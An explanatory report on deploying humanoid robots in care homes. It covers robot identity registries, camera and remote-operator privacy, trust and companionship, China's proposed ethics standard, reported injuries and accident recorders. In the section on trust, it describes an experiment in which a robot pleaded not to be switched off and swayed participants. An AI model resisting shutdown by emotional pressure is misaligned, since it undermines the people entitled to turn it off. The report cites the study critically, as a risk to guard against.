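Because of the fail-passive gap, revocation should not shut down a walking robot immediately. Doors and lifts should stop admitting the robot, and it should finish or abandon its task and sit down. The home also has to choose how recent the revocation check must be. A robot stolen this morning could still get through a door that relies on a list downloaded yesterday, but requiring a live check means a network failure could keep lunch from reaching the residents. A sensible compromise is to accept a day-old list for corridors and require a live check for the medicine room.

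Answering the fourth question requires a similar exchange with the person in control. A remote operator would sign in with a personal key and receive a permission that names the robot and the task and expires after, say, ten minutes. The robot would accept commands only with that permission, sign a record of when control changed, and turn on a light that people nearby could recognize.

### The Drake draft

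*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a registry of such keys. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. This individual draft is in its fifth revision, has no formal standing in the standards process, and expires on 30 April 2027. Christopher Drake lists his affiliation as 1id.com, which runs an implementation of the system, so he has an interest in its adoption.

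The design covers software agents as well as robots, and is modelled on the registration system for internet domain names. A governance authority would set policy, a single operator would keep the register, and competing registrars would enrol the agents and robots. Each agent or robot would receive a permanent identifier of 20 random consonants, which, unlike the Chinese code, would not indicate the maker or model.

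Five "trust tiers" describe how well a registrar can verify the key:

| Tier | Where the key is | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A computer's security chip, called a TPM | The key is hard to extract, and each chip supports only one identity |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | The same, for each token |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | Resistance to extraction, if the vendor confirms it |
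| Virtual | A protected key from a cloud provider | Depends on the provider |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Possession of the key |

To enrol a robot at the sovereign tier, the registrar first checks the chip manufacturer's certificate. It then sends the chip a secret that only that chip can decrypt, and has the chip create a signing key in answer to a fresh challenge. Finally, the register rejects the enrolment if the same chip already supports another identity, which stops someone from using one robot's chip to register many fictitious robots.

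Drake ranks the portable tier alongside the sovereign one. That is reasonable for a software agent but less so for a robot, because someone could move the portable tier's token to another machine. A care home should ask for a chip fixed to the robot's main board instead.

A deeper mismatch is that the draft identifies an "autonomous actor" that can outlive its hardware. An operator can transfer the identity to a new body by enrolling the replacement before removing the old one, and the register would still show the same actor. But if a robot falls on a resident, an investigator needs to know which physical robot it was. Drake leaves the fleet operator to log the change of body in its own records.

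The rules on lost and resold hardware would also be awkward. If a robot's main board burns out and the home has not enrolled a spare key, the owner cannot restore the robot's identity by proving ownership. A chip that has supported one identity can never support another, so the buyer of a second-hand robot could use its chip to enrol it only at a lower tier. In China's system, by contrast, the code is meant to stay with the machine so that the buyer can see the machine's history.

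The draft also does not answer the visitor's last two questions, because Drake treats software checks and permission to do a task as separate layers. He notes that malware on a robot may be able to use the robot's genuine key, and that a dishonest registrar could register false evidence without the central register detecting it. The proposal is best used as a source of methods for enrolling keys, alongside a register of physical robots.

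### What a bystander can learn

Registration systems for cars, aircraft and drones divide information differently between bystanders and authorities. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* quotes a Six Degrees of Robotics post that compares the Chinese code to an aircraft's tail number. Both give a machine a lasting identity, but American aircraft registration makes far more information public.

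| Scheme | What a bystander can learn | Who can find the owner's name | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car number plate | A short number that identifies the car | Usually police and others with an accepted reason | Cameras can record where a car goes |
| US aircraft registration | The tail number and, for many aircraft, the position from radio signals | Anyone, unless a private owner has asked to withhold it | Strangers can follow a private plane |
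| US drone Remote ID | The drone's position and a serial number or temporary ID, plus the position of the controller or take-off point | The aviation regulator and police | A stranger can find the pilot |
| China's humanoid code | The maker, model and serial number, if the code is visible | Not stated | Depends on who sees the live data |

A car's license plate is the best model for identifying robots in a care home. It is short enough for a witness to remember, and it lets the authorities find the owner without making the owner's name public. A visitor is unlikely to remember the full 29-character code, but the robot could keep that in its chip and show a six-character code in large type, much as some American states require delivery robots to carry a number. Six characters from an alphabet of 31, which leaves out easily confused ones such as 0 and O, would give nearly 900 million combinations.

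Remote ID for drones comes closest to showing who is in control. Most drones that need registration in the United States must broadcast data, including the controller's position, about once a second, and anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive it. But the controller's position would be little help in a care home, where a robot's operator might be in another country. A visitor there needs to know that a person is steering the robot and which company employs them.

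Constant broadcasting would also be much more intrusive indoors. Someone with a receiver in the car park could follow the robot from room to room and learn when each resident eats. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a hobbyist's privacy challenge to Remote ID, but its reasoning concerned drones flying in plain view. Instead of broadcasting constantly, a robot could reply only to a phone held close to it, and give passers-by a temporary number that changes daily.

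The drone rule does not require drones to sign their broadcasts, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there. The IETF has already published standards for signing these broadcasts, and unlike Drake's draft, they have been through the formal process.

### Objections to registers

Six Degrees of Robotics warns that taking part in China's register "creates a continuous data relationship between the state and the machine itself". Biometric Update doubts that other countries would adopt a scheme that gives the Chinese state continuous access. The concern is justified because even joint wear and battery use can show when a household is awake or away. But a register can identify a robot without such data. It could hold the robot's identity code, public key, responsible company and approved software versions, and leave performance data with the owner. Rejecting a register also would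 not end surveillance by makers, as Unitree's G1 was already sending battery and joint data to outside servers in 2025.

Makers could also use identity checks to lock in their customers. If only the maker can authorize a repair or re-bind the code, it can shut out independent workshops and charge what it likes. Xinhua's Chinese report says that the "managing party" gives the authorization, which could mean the maker, the owner or the platform. Safety is a good reason to control repairs, but a published test would work as well as the maker's approval, and any workshop whose repair passed could update the record. Attestation should reveal that an owner has changed the software without stopping the robot from running it. A university laboratory could then experiment with its robots, and the care home could still keep its doors closed to a modified robot.

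The Next Web points out that makers must submit detailed technical data for every unit, which burdens small companies most. Maxnova, a company in the Hubei project, told ECNS that taking part reduces its maintenance costs. It gave no figures, and it is not a neutral source because it participates in the project and hopes to strengthen its brand.

Hobbyists need an exemption from registration more than a discount. The American drone rules exempt recreational drones that weigh 250 g or less. For robots, the energy released in a fall would be a reasonable threshold, and a better one than weight alone. A 2 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 15 cm releases about 3 J, compared with about 410 J for the care-home robot. A hobbyist's larger robot could also go unregistered while it stays in a private workshop, and would have to be registered only before it worked among the public.

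The hardest practical problem may be that registers do not recognize each other. Yu Xiuming, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, hopes the code will support international mutual recognition. The Next Web notes that the United States and Europe so far have no equivalent register. SESEC reports that every company on the Chinese committee is Chinese-owned, so a foreign maker would have to adopt a code it had little part in designing. A household in Germany that bought a Chinese humanoid might find a valid code on it but have no way to look up the robot's recall history.

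Drake proposes a single global register, because separate ones would let the same chip obtain an identity from each. This matters less for robots than for software agents, which could profit from thousands of false identities, because each robot identity would still need a 60 kg body to do any work. Aviation is a better precedent. Each country keeps its own register but uses an agreed prefix, so anyone who sees a tail number knows which country to ask. Robot registers could do the same and agree on a few facts that each must provide on request, such as whether a robot is stolen, scrapped or under recall.

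Countries that do not trust each other's records could put them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no participant can change unnoticed. This would show whether someone had later removed a recall, but not whether the original entry was true. Because entries are permanent, a blockchain is also unsuitable for owners' names or service histories that people may have a right to delete. A few dozen national registers could use a simpler method, in which each publishes a signed digital fingerprint of its records every day and the others keep copies of the fingerprints to detect changes to earlier records.

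## Protecting the people around the robot from surveillance and manipulation

A visitor can use a register to identify the robot beside her father's bed, but not to find out what it is recording or who is watching. The home can't remove the cameras, because the VLA needs them, so it has to control where the images go, who sees them and how long anyone keeps them. It also has to consider how the robot influences people, since residents may confide in a talking humanoid or follow its instructions.

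### Where the images go

The care-home robot's images may go to four places, even if no intruder gets in:

- **The robot's own computer** uses them to walk and grip, and can discard them within seconds.
- **A planner in the cloud** may need a steady supply. At ER 2's rate of one image per second, the robot would send out 57,600 images in a 16-hour day.
- **A remote operator** needs continuous video, and often sound, to steer the robot.
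- **A training archive** keeps recordings so that the maker can improve its model.

Turning off training may not change what the cloud planner and the operator can see. To check, an assessor should change the robot's settings one at a time and record its network traffic. Two compressed video streams of 2 megabits per second each would total 1.8 GB an hour, which is easy to notice. Occasional still images are easier to miss, so the maker should also explain what each connection carries.

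### What NEO's operators can see

1X's NEO is the best-documented case of remote operation in homes. The company calls the feature Expert Mode, and SMARTmania describes how a session works:

1. The owner schedules a time for the session.
2. At that time, the owner lets the operator in with a voice command or a phone.
3. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about the eye level of an adult.
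4. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the operator is connected.
5. The robot's model learns from the session, so that it should need less help next time.

The robot can still be clumsy when a human operates it. In one of the first press tests, the remotely steered NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

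1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark areas that the robot may not enter, such as a bedroom. Blurring people still leaves letters and medicine packets visible. It also has to work almost perfectly, because if it missed a person in 1% of frames, an hour of video at 30 frames per second would contain about 1,080 clear images of them. The assessor should also ask whether the blurring happens on the robot or on a server, since a server would receive the clear images before blurring them.

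No-entry areas don't stop a robot in the corridor from looking into a room through an open door. They are also too restrictive for a care home, where a robot may have to take meals to the bedrooms. The home needs separate settings for whether the robot can enter a room, record in it, and let an operator see inside.

Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. A daughter could use this to check on her father, but she could also watch his carer, and a controlling partner could watch a spouse. SMARTmania describes the lights changing colour only when 1X's experts connect, so a buyer should check whether they also change when the owner connects.

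1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes. Sharing is optional, and the company promises that the robot will work without it. The first owners will probably need the most remote sessions.

### Why the buyer's consent is not enough

The person who accepts the terms is only one of the people on camera. In a home with 40 residents, 35 staff and two regular visitors per resident, the robot might record 155 people, though perhaps only one manager signed the contract.

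Visitors to a care home can read a notice at the entrance, but they can't refuse the cameras without giving up the visit. Staff depend on their employer, so the European Data Protection Board considers their consent unlikely to be freely given. Some residents with dementia cannot understand what they would be agreeing to. A legal representative may be able to decide for them, but if a resident covers her face or turns away whenever the robot comes in, the home should treat that as a refusal.

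EU law does not always require consent. A home might instead rely on a legitimate interest in running the robot safely, though health data is subject to stricter conditions. The home would then have to show that the recording is necessary, which is much easier for images used to prevent a collision and deleted within seconds than for a video archive used to improve a commercial product. Residents who refuse should get their meals from a person, without delay.

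Consent given at the start also doesn't control what happens to the recordings later. Guo (2022), in *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, reported that contract workers in Venezuela had posted images from test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners in online groups. iRobot had sent the images to another company for labelling, and said that the test users had agreed to share data.

A maker's own employees can also misuse recordings. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of recordings from women's cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring settled. According to the complaint, the viewing went on for months until a colleague noticed, so access logs are of little use unless somebody reviews them.

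### What an assessor should require

| Requirement | What the maker should provide | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A sign of remote control | A light and a spoken announcement that the operator cannot switch off | Connect as an operator and try to suppress them, then ask residents what they mean |
| Private areas | Separate settings for entry, recording and remote viewing | Leave a bedroom door open and inspect the operator's view from the corridor |
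| Vetted operators | Background checks, personal logins and no way to save images privately | Compare a sample of the maker's logs with the home's own record of sessions |
| Deletion | A stated period for each kind of recording | Show the robot a letter with an invented name, then later request everything the maker holds |

The light matters most to people who were not there when the session began. It should depend directly on the remote connection, so that the robot cannot accept an operator's commands while the light is off. Some residents won't see the light or know what it means, so the robot should also announce the operator aloud.

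Masking a private area in the video is harder than keeping the robot out of the area, because masking requires precise estimates of the robot's position and heading. A 2° heading error shifts the edge of the mask by about 17 cm at a doorway 5 m away, enough to uncover part of a bed. The mask should therefore extend well beyond the door frame.

The home could ask the maker to delete images sent to a cloud planner as soon as the planner has processed them, and to keep no video of remote sessions unless something went wrong. The maker should need separate permission before using recordings for training, since deleting a video later does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The letter test can catch a maker that kept a recording it should have deleted, but an auditor would also have to inspect the maker's systems because the test can't prove that no copy exists.

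Operators need instructions for emergencies as well. One who sees a resident on the floor from another continent has to know whom to call.

### How far people trust robots

Privacy controls do not stop a robot from influencing the people around it. In the best-known experiment on over-trust, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led 26 participants to a meeting room, making an obvious navigation mistake on the way for half of them. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it rather than leaving the way they had come in. Some may have guessed that a university experiment would not put them in real danger, but the robot's earlier mistake evidently did little to reduce their trust.

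In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested people's trust in a remotely controlled robot by placing it outside a locked student dormitory and having it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, but 16 of 21 let it in when it carried food for an invented delivery company. The samples are small, but they suggest that care home staff could be less likely to ask whether a robot belongs there if it is carrying a tray of meals. Staff training should cover this, even if the doors check each robot's key.

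A robot's apparent feelings can also affect how people treat it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), a small humanoid begged some participants not to turn it off, and 13 of the 43 who heard this left it on. A care-home robot should never plead like this, since a resident who hesitates to turn off a robot may also hesitate to refuse it.

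These experiments show that people defer to robots in short encounters. None involved frail residents who had lived with a robot for months, so the results don't show how often this deference leads to harm in a care home.

### Companionship for lonely people

Robots designed for companionship are already on sale. UBTech unveiled its lifelike U1 series in June 2026. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), pre-orders passed 13,361 within days, more than ten times the company's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. UBTech says the robots offer "emotional companionship" and are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners.

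There is some trial evidence that companion robots reduce loneliness. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility either to sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, or to the usual activities. After 12 weeks, loneliness had fallen significantly in the Paro group compared with the control group. A lonely resident may have nobody to talk to at night, and it seems harsh to deny her a comfort because it comes from a machine.

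*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian facilities. It compared a working Paro with usual care and with the same seal when its robotic functions were switched off. The working Paro did better than usual care on some measures of mood and agitation, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping residents engaged, so the robotic functions may contribute less than the comparison with usual care suggests. Paro has no camera and cannot walk, so neither trial shows that a resident needs a 60 kg humanoid for company.

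The case for limits is strongest where a maker profits from people's attachment to its robot. A robot that can tell when a resident feels lonely could comfort her or use the moment to sell her a subscription. China Daily reports that the U1 recognizes more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. At 90%, a robot that judged a resident's mood 50 times a day would be wrong about five times. The EU's AI Act bans inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, so a care home there would also have to keep such a robot from inferring its staff's emotions.

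*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) objects that such comfort depends on people deceiving themselves about what the robot is. That may be true of a resident who believes the robot loves her, but people can enjoy a robot's company while knowing it is a machine. A more practical objection is that a home might cut staff time because the robot keeps residents occupied. The home should therefore record how much time residents spend with people before and after the robot arrives, to check whether it is replacing human company.

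Attachment to a robot also makes it more painful when the maker goes out of business. When the American company Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing, families learned that Moxie, its robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's cloud. Buyers of a companion robot should ask which functions would continue if the maker closed.

### China's proposed ethics standard

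On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would address several of these problems. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk points out that the comment period lasts only a week and concerns whether to start work on the standard. The ministry would normally consult again once there is a draft.

*Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) lists Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech among the standard's drafters. These companies know what their robots can do, but UBTech sells companion robots and would be helping to decide how much companionship is "excessive". Care providers, older people and disability groups should have an equal say in that decision.

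Xinhua summarizes the main requirements. The table shows how far a tester could check them.

| Planned requirement | Could a tester check it? | What the text still has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Constant disclosure that it is a robot | Yes | Whether this means a light, a label or speech |
| Confirmation before intimate contact | Mostly | Which contact is intimate, and who may confirm it |
| One-touch switch for the emotional mode | Yes | What stops and what keeps working |
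| No encouragement of emotional dependence | In part | Which words and behaviours count |
| Limits on excessive companionship | Not yet | What is excessive |
| Encrypted biometric data and timed deletion | Yes, with access to the maker's systems | Who holds the keys, and the time limits |
| Unique, tamper-proof identifier | Yes | How the robot proves that the number is its own |

The effect of the first requirement depends heavily on its wording. Xinhua describes continuous disclosure while the robot is on, while Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* describes a statement at each start followed by periodic reminders. A permanent visible marker would suit the care home better than speech, because a resident with dementia might find repeated announcements confusing or upsetting.

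Nancy Dai, who studies how people interact with AI at City University of Hong Kong, singles out the rule on intimate contact because everyday AI has mostly had no body, according to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. It would be easy to test whether a robot waits for a "yes" before touching someone, but harder to decide what should count as a "yes" from a resident who agrees to everything. The robot should also stop if the resident pulls away. The switch that turns off the emotional mode needs a similar check, to make sure it doesn't also disable the alert for a resident who has fallen.

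A tester could use scripted conversations to check whether a robot encourages people to depend on it. For example, she might tell the robot in 300 conversations that she is going to see her daughter instead of staying to talk. If the robot never discouraged her from going, she could put the rate of discouragement below about 1%, as with the 300 tray deliveries. This test would detect manipulative phrases, but not a dependence that grows over months of kind, harmless remarks.

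China's science ministry addresses the cause of that problem in guidelines that, according to Head Topics, tell developers not to optimize for longer use or deeper attachment. An auditor could check compliance in the maker's training objectives and sales targets without measuring anyone's feelings, so the mandatory standard should include this rule.

The industry ministry wants companionship and safety functions, especially those for older people, to remain available without a paywall, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı*. That would protect a resident from having to pay more to keep a robot she has grown attached to. Head Topics reports that some researchers and Chinese internet users suspect a further motive for the limits, since falling marriage and birth rates may make officials wary of anything that makes single life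 more comfortable. Even if they are right, concern about those rates would be a poor reason to limit an 85-year-old widow's access to a companion robot.

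## Recording behaviour, investigating accidents and paying for harm

Humanoids have injured people, mostly spectators at shows. How much anyone can learn from those injuries depends on what the robot recorded, who investigates and who has to pay.

### Reported injuries

The most widely reported case happened around the start of June 2026 at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. A Unitree G1 was performing martial arts when it turned and kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen. According to Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手* (2026), he was not seriously hurt, but his parents called the police and complained that the staff did nothing. The park later posted videos of the robot wearing an apology sign, and hung up on a newspaper that asked for an explanation.

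Nobody has publicly established who was controlling the robot. The parents said staff were operating it, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), but Notizie.it's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* found no official confirmation. The video alone can't show whether an operator gave a bad command, started a preset routine too close to the crowd, or lost control of the robot.

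A worse injury received little attention for nine months. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, as the magazine 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reported in August. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error. The girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records but received neither. Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reports that staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened. The company that runs the museum's exhibits has settled with the family on undisclosed terms, and the robot shows continue.

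At least two other people have been hurt. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned route in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an older spectator, who suffered soft-tissue injuries. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) reports that in March a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face with its arm, but this is weaker evidence because an AI system wrote the summary.

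Other failures caused no reported injury but could have. Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 that lost control and damaged equipment during a test in July 2025. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day and then kicked at the performers around it. NDTV says the number of people nearby confused the robot, but gives no data to support this.

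The performance areas in Urumqi, Chengdu and Xiangyang had no physical barriers. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that the industry has no common standard for shows, so precautions such as a stage, a cordon or a safety attendant depend on each operator's sense of responsibility. Barriers are a cheap way to protect people at a show, but they aren't an option in a care home's corridors.

### The Figure lawsuit

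In the best-known US dispute, Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, alleges that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns. He sued Figure in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). No injury to a person has been reported in connection with the dispute.

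According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning robot had already cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also says the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. Yang and colleagues cite his allegation that the robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

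Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it will disprove his claims in court. No court appears to have ruled on them. The case concerns his dismissal, so it might end without settling how hard the robot can hit. The test records would be more useful to a buyer than the verdict, especially any that show the measured force, the contact area, the robot's speed and whether its protective functions were switched on.

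### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the hours of use, and neither number is available for humanoids.

Public databases collect incidents mainly from news reports. The AI Incident Database lists the Urumqi kick as *Incident 1536*, and the OECD's monitor has an entry for the Figure lawsuit, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). These databases help researchers find cases, but counting their entries would mix injuries with allegations. They can also miss accidents that the press does not report, and the Xiangyang injury nearly went unreported.

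Existing reporting duties cover only some accidents. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product kills someone or seriously harms their health. A robot sold only to care homes may fall outside that rule. American employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and a worker's hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. This duty does not cover injured visitors.

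The hours of use are even less certain. China's platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots by June 2026, but that total counts an unsold robot in a warehouse the same as one that performs every day. The table shows how much the hours of use matter, using the four injuries described above and assuming, for illustration, that 20,000 humanoids were in use that year.

| Assumption | Injuries per hour |
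|---|---|
| 2,000 hours per robot, all injuries known | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 hours per robot, all injuries known | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 hours per robot, one injury in ten known | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest. Even a precise figure would mostly describe robots dancing and kicking near crowds, which has little in common with carrying meals. A rise in injuries would not show that robots were becoming more dangerous, because spectators will be near them far more often. One forecast in 中国新闻周刊 has China's robot rental market growing from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

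Fleet monitoring could supply the missing numbers. Suppose a fault injures someone once every 50,000 hours. A care home with one robot working 16 hours a day would see such an injury about once in nine years, and would probably attribute it to bad luck. A regulator that received reports on 500 such robots would see more than one a week.

Each incident report should give the model, software version, task, severity of the injury and who was in control. Makers should also report monthly operating hours for each software version, including months without accidents. There is a precedent in the United States, where regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The main difficulty is that a maker reporting every bump will look worse than one that overlooks them. Injuries that need hospital treatment are therefore a better basis for comparing makers,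 while near misses are more useful for tracking one maker's fleet over time.

### What a recorder has to hold

Xie Shaofeng, who chairs China's humanoid standards committee, told Xinhua that it is hard to separate misuse from a product defect without trustworthy, real-time data. The care-home robot would need at least these records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Camera, scanner, joint, tilt and force data | What could the robot detect, and how did it move? |
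| Instruction and its sender | What was it supposed to do? |
| Model, software and settings | Was this the version the certifier tested? |
| Proposed action | What did the VLA output? |
| Executed action | What did the motors do? |
| Monitor interventions | Did a safety filter change or block the proposal? |
| Control log | Was the model, a staff member or a remote operator in control? |
| Faults, battery state and repairs | Did a component fail? |

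Investigators need a record of both the action the VLA proposed and the action the robot executed. If the VLA commanded 0.8 m/s near a visitor and a filter reduced it to 0.5 m/s, a recording of the motors alone would make the VLA's commanded speed seem lower than it was.

Recording everything indefinitely would be expensive and intrusive. A robot with 30 joints that stored the position, speed and torque of each one 500 times a second, using four bytes per value, would produce about 0.65 GB an hour. Adding two compressed video streams would bring the total for a 16-hour day to about 39 GB.

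A practical compromise is to overwrite the full data every ten minutes unless there is a fall, a hard contact, a protective stop or a request from staff to keep it. A much smaller log of instructions, versions and interventions could last for years. However, some harm would not trigger any of these conditions. If the robot gave a resident the wrong tablets and staff discovered it that evening, the small log would show the instruction, but the video would already have been overwritten.

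The recorder needs its own small battery, because a power failure may have caused the fall. It also needs one clock for all its data, since a half-second discrepancy could reverse the apparent order of a stop command and a collision. To expose later tampering, it can chain its entries with digital fingerprints and send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every few minutes. This does not stop a compromised computer from recording false data, so the recorder should take some signals directly from the sensors and the safety controller.

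An investigator may also want to rerun the model on the recorded images, which requires the exact model, its settings and any random numbers it used. If the planner ran in the cloud, its provider has to keep the old version, but a planner can be withdrawn within months of its release.

### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened.

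Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The recorder, a device or a software module, securely stores data from the robot's sensors, motors and control decisions. They offered the draft for discussion, so it is not an established standard. A maker using a VLA would have to decide what counts as a control decision, because the model may output joint angles without selecting a named action such as "avoid the visitor".

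Investigators can rarely explain an accident from data alone, so the researchers also designed mock investigations. In a scenario from *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed at home while her assistance robot wanders aimlessly. The robot could have caused the bruises on her legs, and it failed to call for help. The investigators have to work out whether the robot caused her fall, made matters worse or only failed to raise the alarm.

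Volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators, who compare the robot's records with what people remember. Because the organizers know what happened, they can check whether the investigators reach the right answer. This is a good way to find out what data the records lack before anyone gets hurt, and a maker could run the same exercise with its own robot. The maker would still need a separate physical test to show that the recorder survives a fall.

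IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The standard does not make any level compulsory, but a care home could specify a minimum level for investigators in its purchase contract. A high level for users would not guarantee that an investigator could reconstruct a fall.

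### What EU law requires robots to log

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation includes two logging duties.

| Data | Machines covered | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Machinery in general | Five years after the upload |
| Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines that work with varying autonomy | One year after collection |

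The first log could show that someone had updated the care-home robot's safety controller a week before an accident. The second could show why a detector trained to recognise people did not trigger a stop, provided the detector counts as self-evolving.

Neither duty clearly covers the ordinary decisions of a VLA that has no safety function, and neither requires a record of who was steering the robot. The Regulation requires these logs "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and it does not give an injured visitor a right to read them.

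### Investigating a fall in the corridor

Consider an invented accident. On a Tuesday evening, a 70-year-old visitor steps out of room 4 as the care-home robot approaches with a tray. The robot falls on her and breaks her hip. Its recorder shows the following sequence, in seconds before the impact:

1. **2.0 s:** The VLA's plan calls for walking to room 6 at 0.5 m/s. No remote operator is connected.
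2. **1.6 s:** The laser scanner detects the visitor 1.2 m ahead.
3. **1.5 s:** The safety controller orders a stop while the robot's left foot is in the air.
4. **1.1 s:** The left foot lands, and the joint data suggest that it slides forward 12 cm.
5. **0.8 s:** The robot tilts too far for the balance controller to recover.
6. **0 s:** The robot hits the visitor.

Staff should first help the visitor and call an ambulance. One of them should then press a button that preserves the recording, and photograph the floor before anyone cleans it. Nobody should restart the robot, because that could overwrite data. The home should keep other robots with the same software away from people until someone has reviewed the recording.

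The maker may be the only party able to decode the data, and the data may show that the maker was at fault. The home also has a conflict of interest, since a member of staff may have left the floor wet. The maker and the home should therefore make two copies together, check that their digital fingerprints match, and give one copy to a neutral party. The purchase contract should require a readable format or a tool to decode the data.

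Access should depend on what each person needs. The maker's engineers need the robot's joint data and software versions, but not the names of residents in the video. Under EU data protection law, the visitor can request her own personal data, though the home may have to blur other people. The home's insurer needs the data relevant to her claim, not the previous week's recordings. Police, safety inspectors and courts may have the power to demand more.

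Even a complete recording leaves some causes difficult to separate:

| Possible cause | Most useful evidence | Could the records settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A remote operator's mistake | Control log | Yes, if the log is genuine |
| Late detection | Scanner data and the position of the door | Mostly |
| A stop at a bad moment in the step | Joint data and repeated stopping trials | The timing, but not whether another moment would have been safe |
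| A worn ankle joint | Torque history and physical inspection | Mostly, after the inspection |
| A faulty software update | Trials of the old and new versions | Only if the trials reproduce the conditions |
| A wet floor | Photographs, witnesses and joint data | Not alone, since the soup may have spilled during the fall |
| A push or grab by the visitor | Video and force data | Not if the camera's view was blocked |

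Several causes may have combined. The robot might have stayed upright if it had stopped with both feet down on the slippery floor, or mid-step on a dry one. An investigator who had to choose a single cause could blame the cleaner and leave the stopping problem unfixed in every other robot of that model.

An investigator can answer some of the "what if" questions by rerunning the VLA. For example, they could remove a reflection from the camera images and check whether the planned speed changes. That would show how the model responds to those images, but not whether the visitor would have avoided injury.

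### Independent investigation

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who pays. Under Annex 13 to the international aviation convention, investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the aircraft was designed or built can take part, so investigators can draw on the manufacturer's expertise without putting the manufacturer in charge.

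| Question | Airline accident | Typical robot accident today |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the investigation? | An independent public body | The operator or maker, sometimes with police or a workplace inspector |
| What data are available? | Crash-resistant recorders with required contents | Whatever the maker chose to record, plus any legally required logs |
| Who learns the result? | Usually the public | Often only the parties |
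| What happens next? | Published safety recommendations | Repairs, a settlement or a recall |

The Xiangyang case was settled privately. The parents reportedly accepted the outcome, and the museum promised to review its safety risks. But the settlement did not give other museums with the same robot a published explanation of why the operator made the error or whether the controls made it likely.

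American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of damages lawsuits. This helps investigators obtain candid accounts, but injured people still need evidence for their claims. Investigators of robot accidents could publish the technical facts and protect witness statements, leaving the courts to decide fault.

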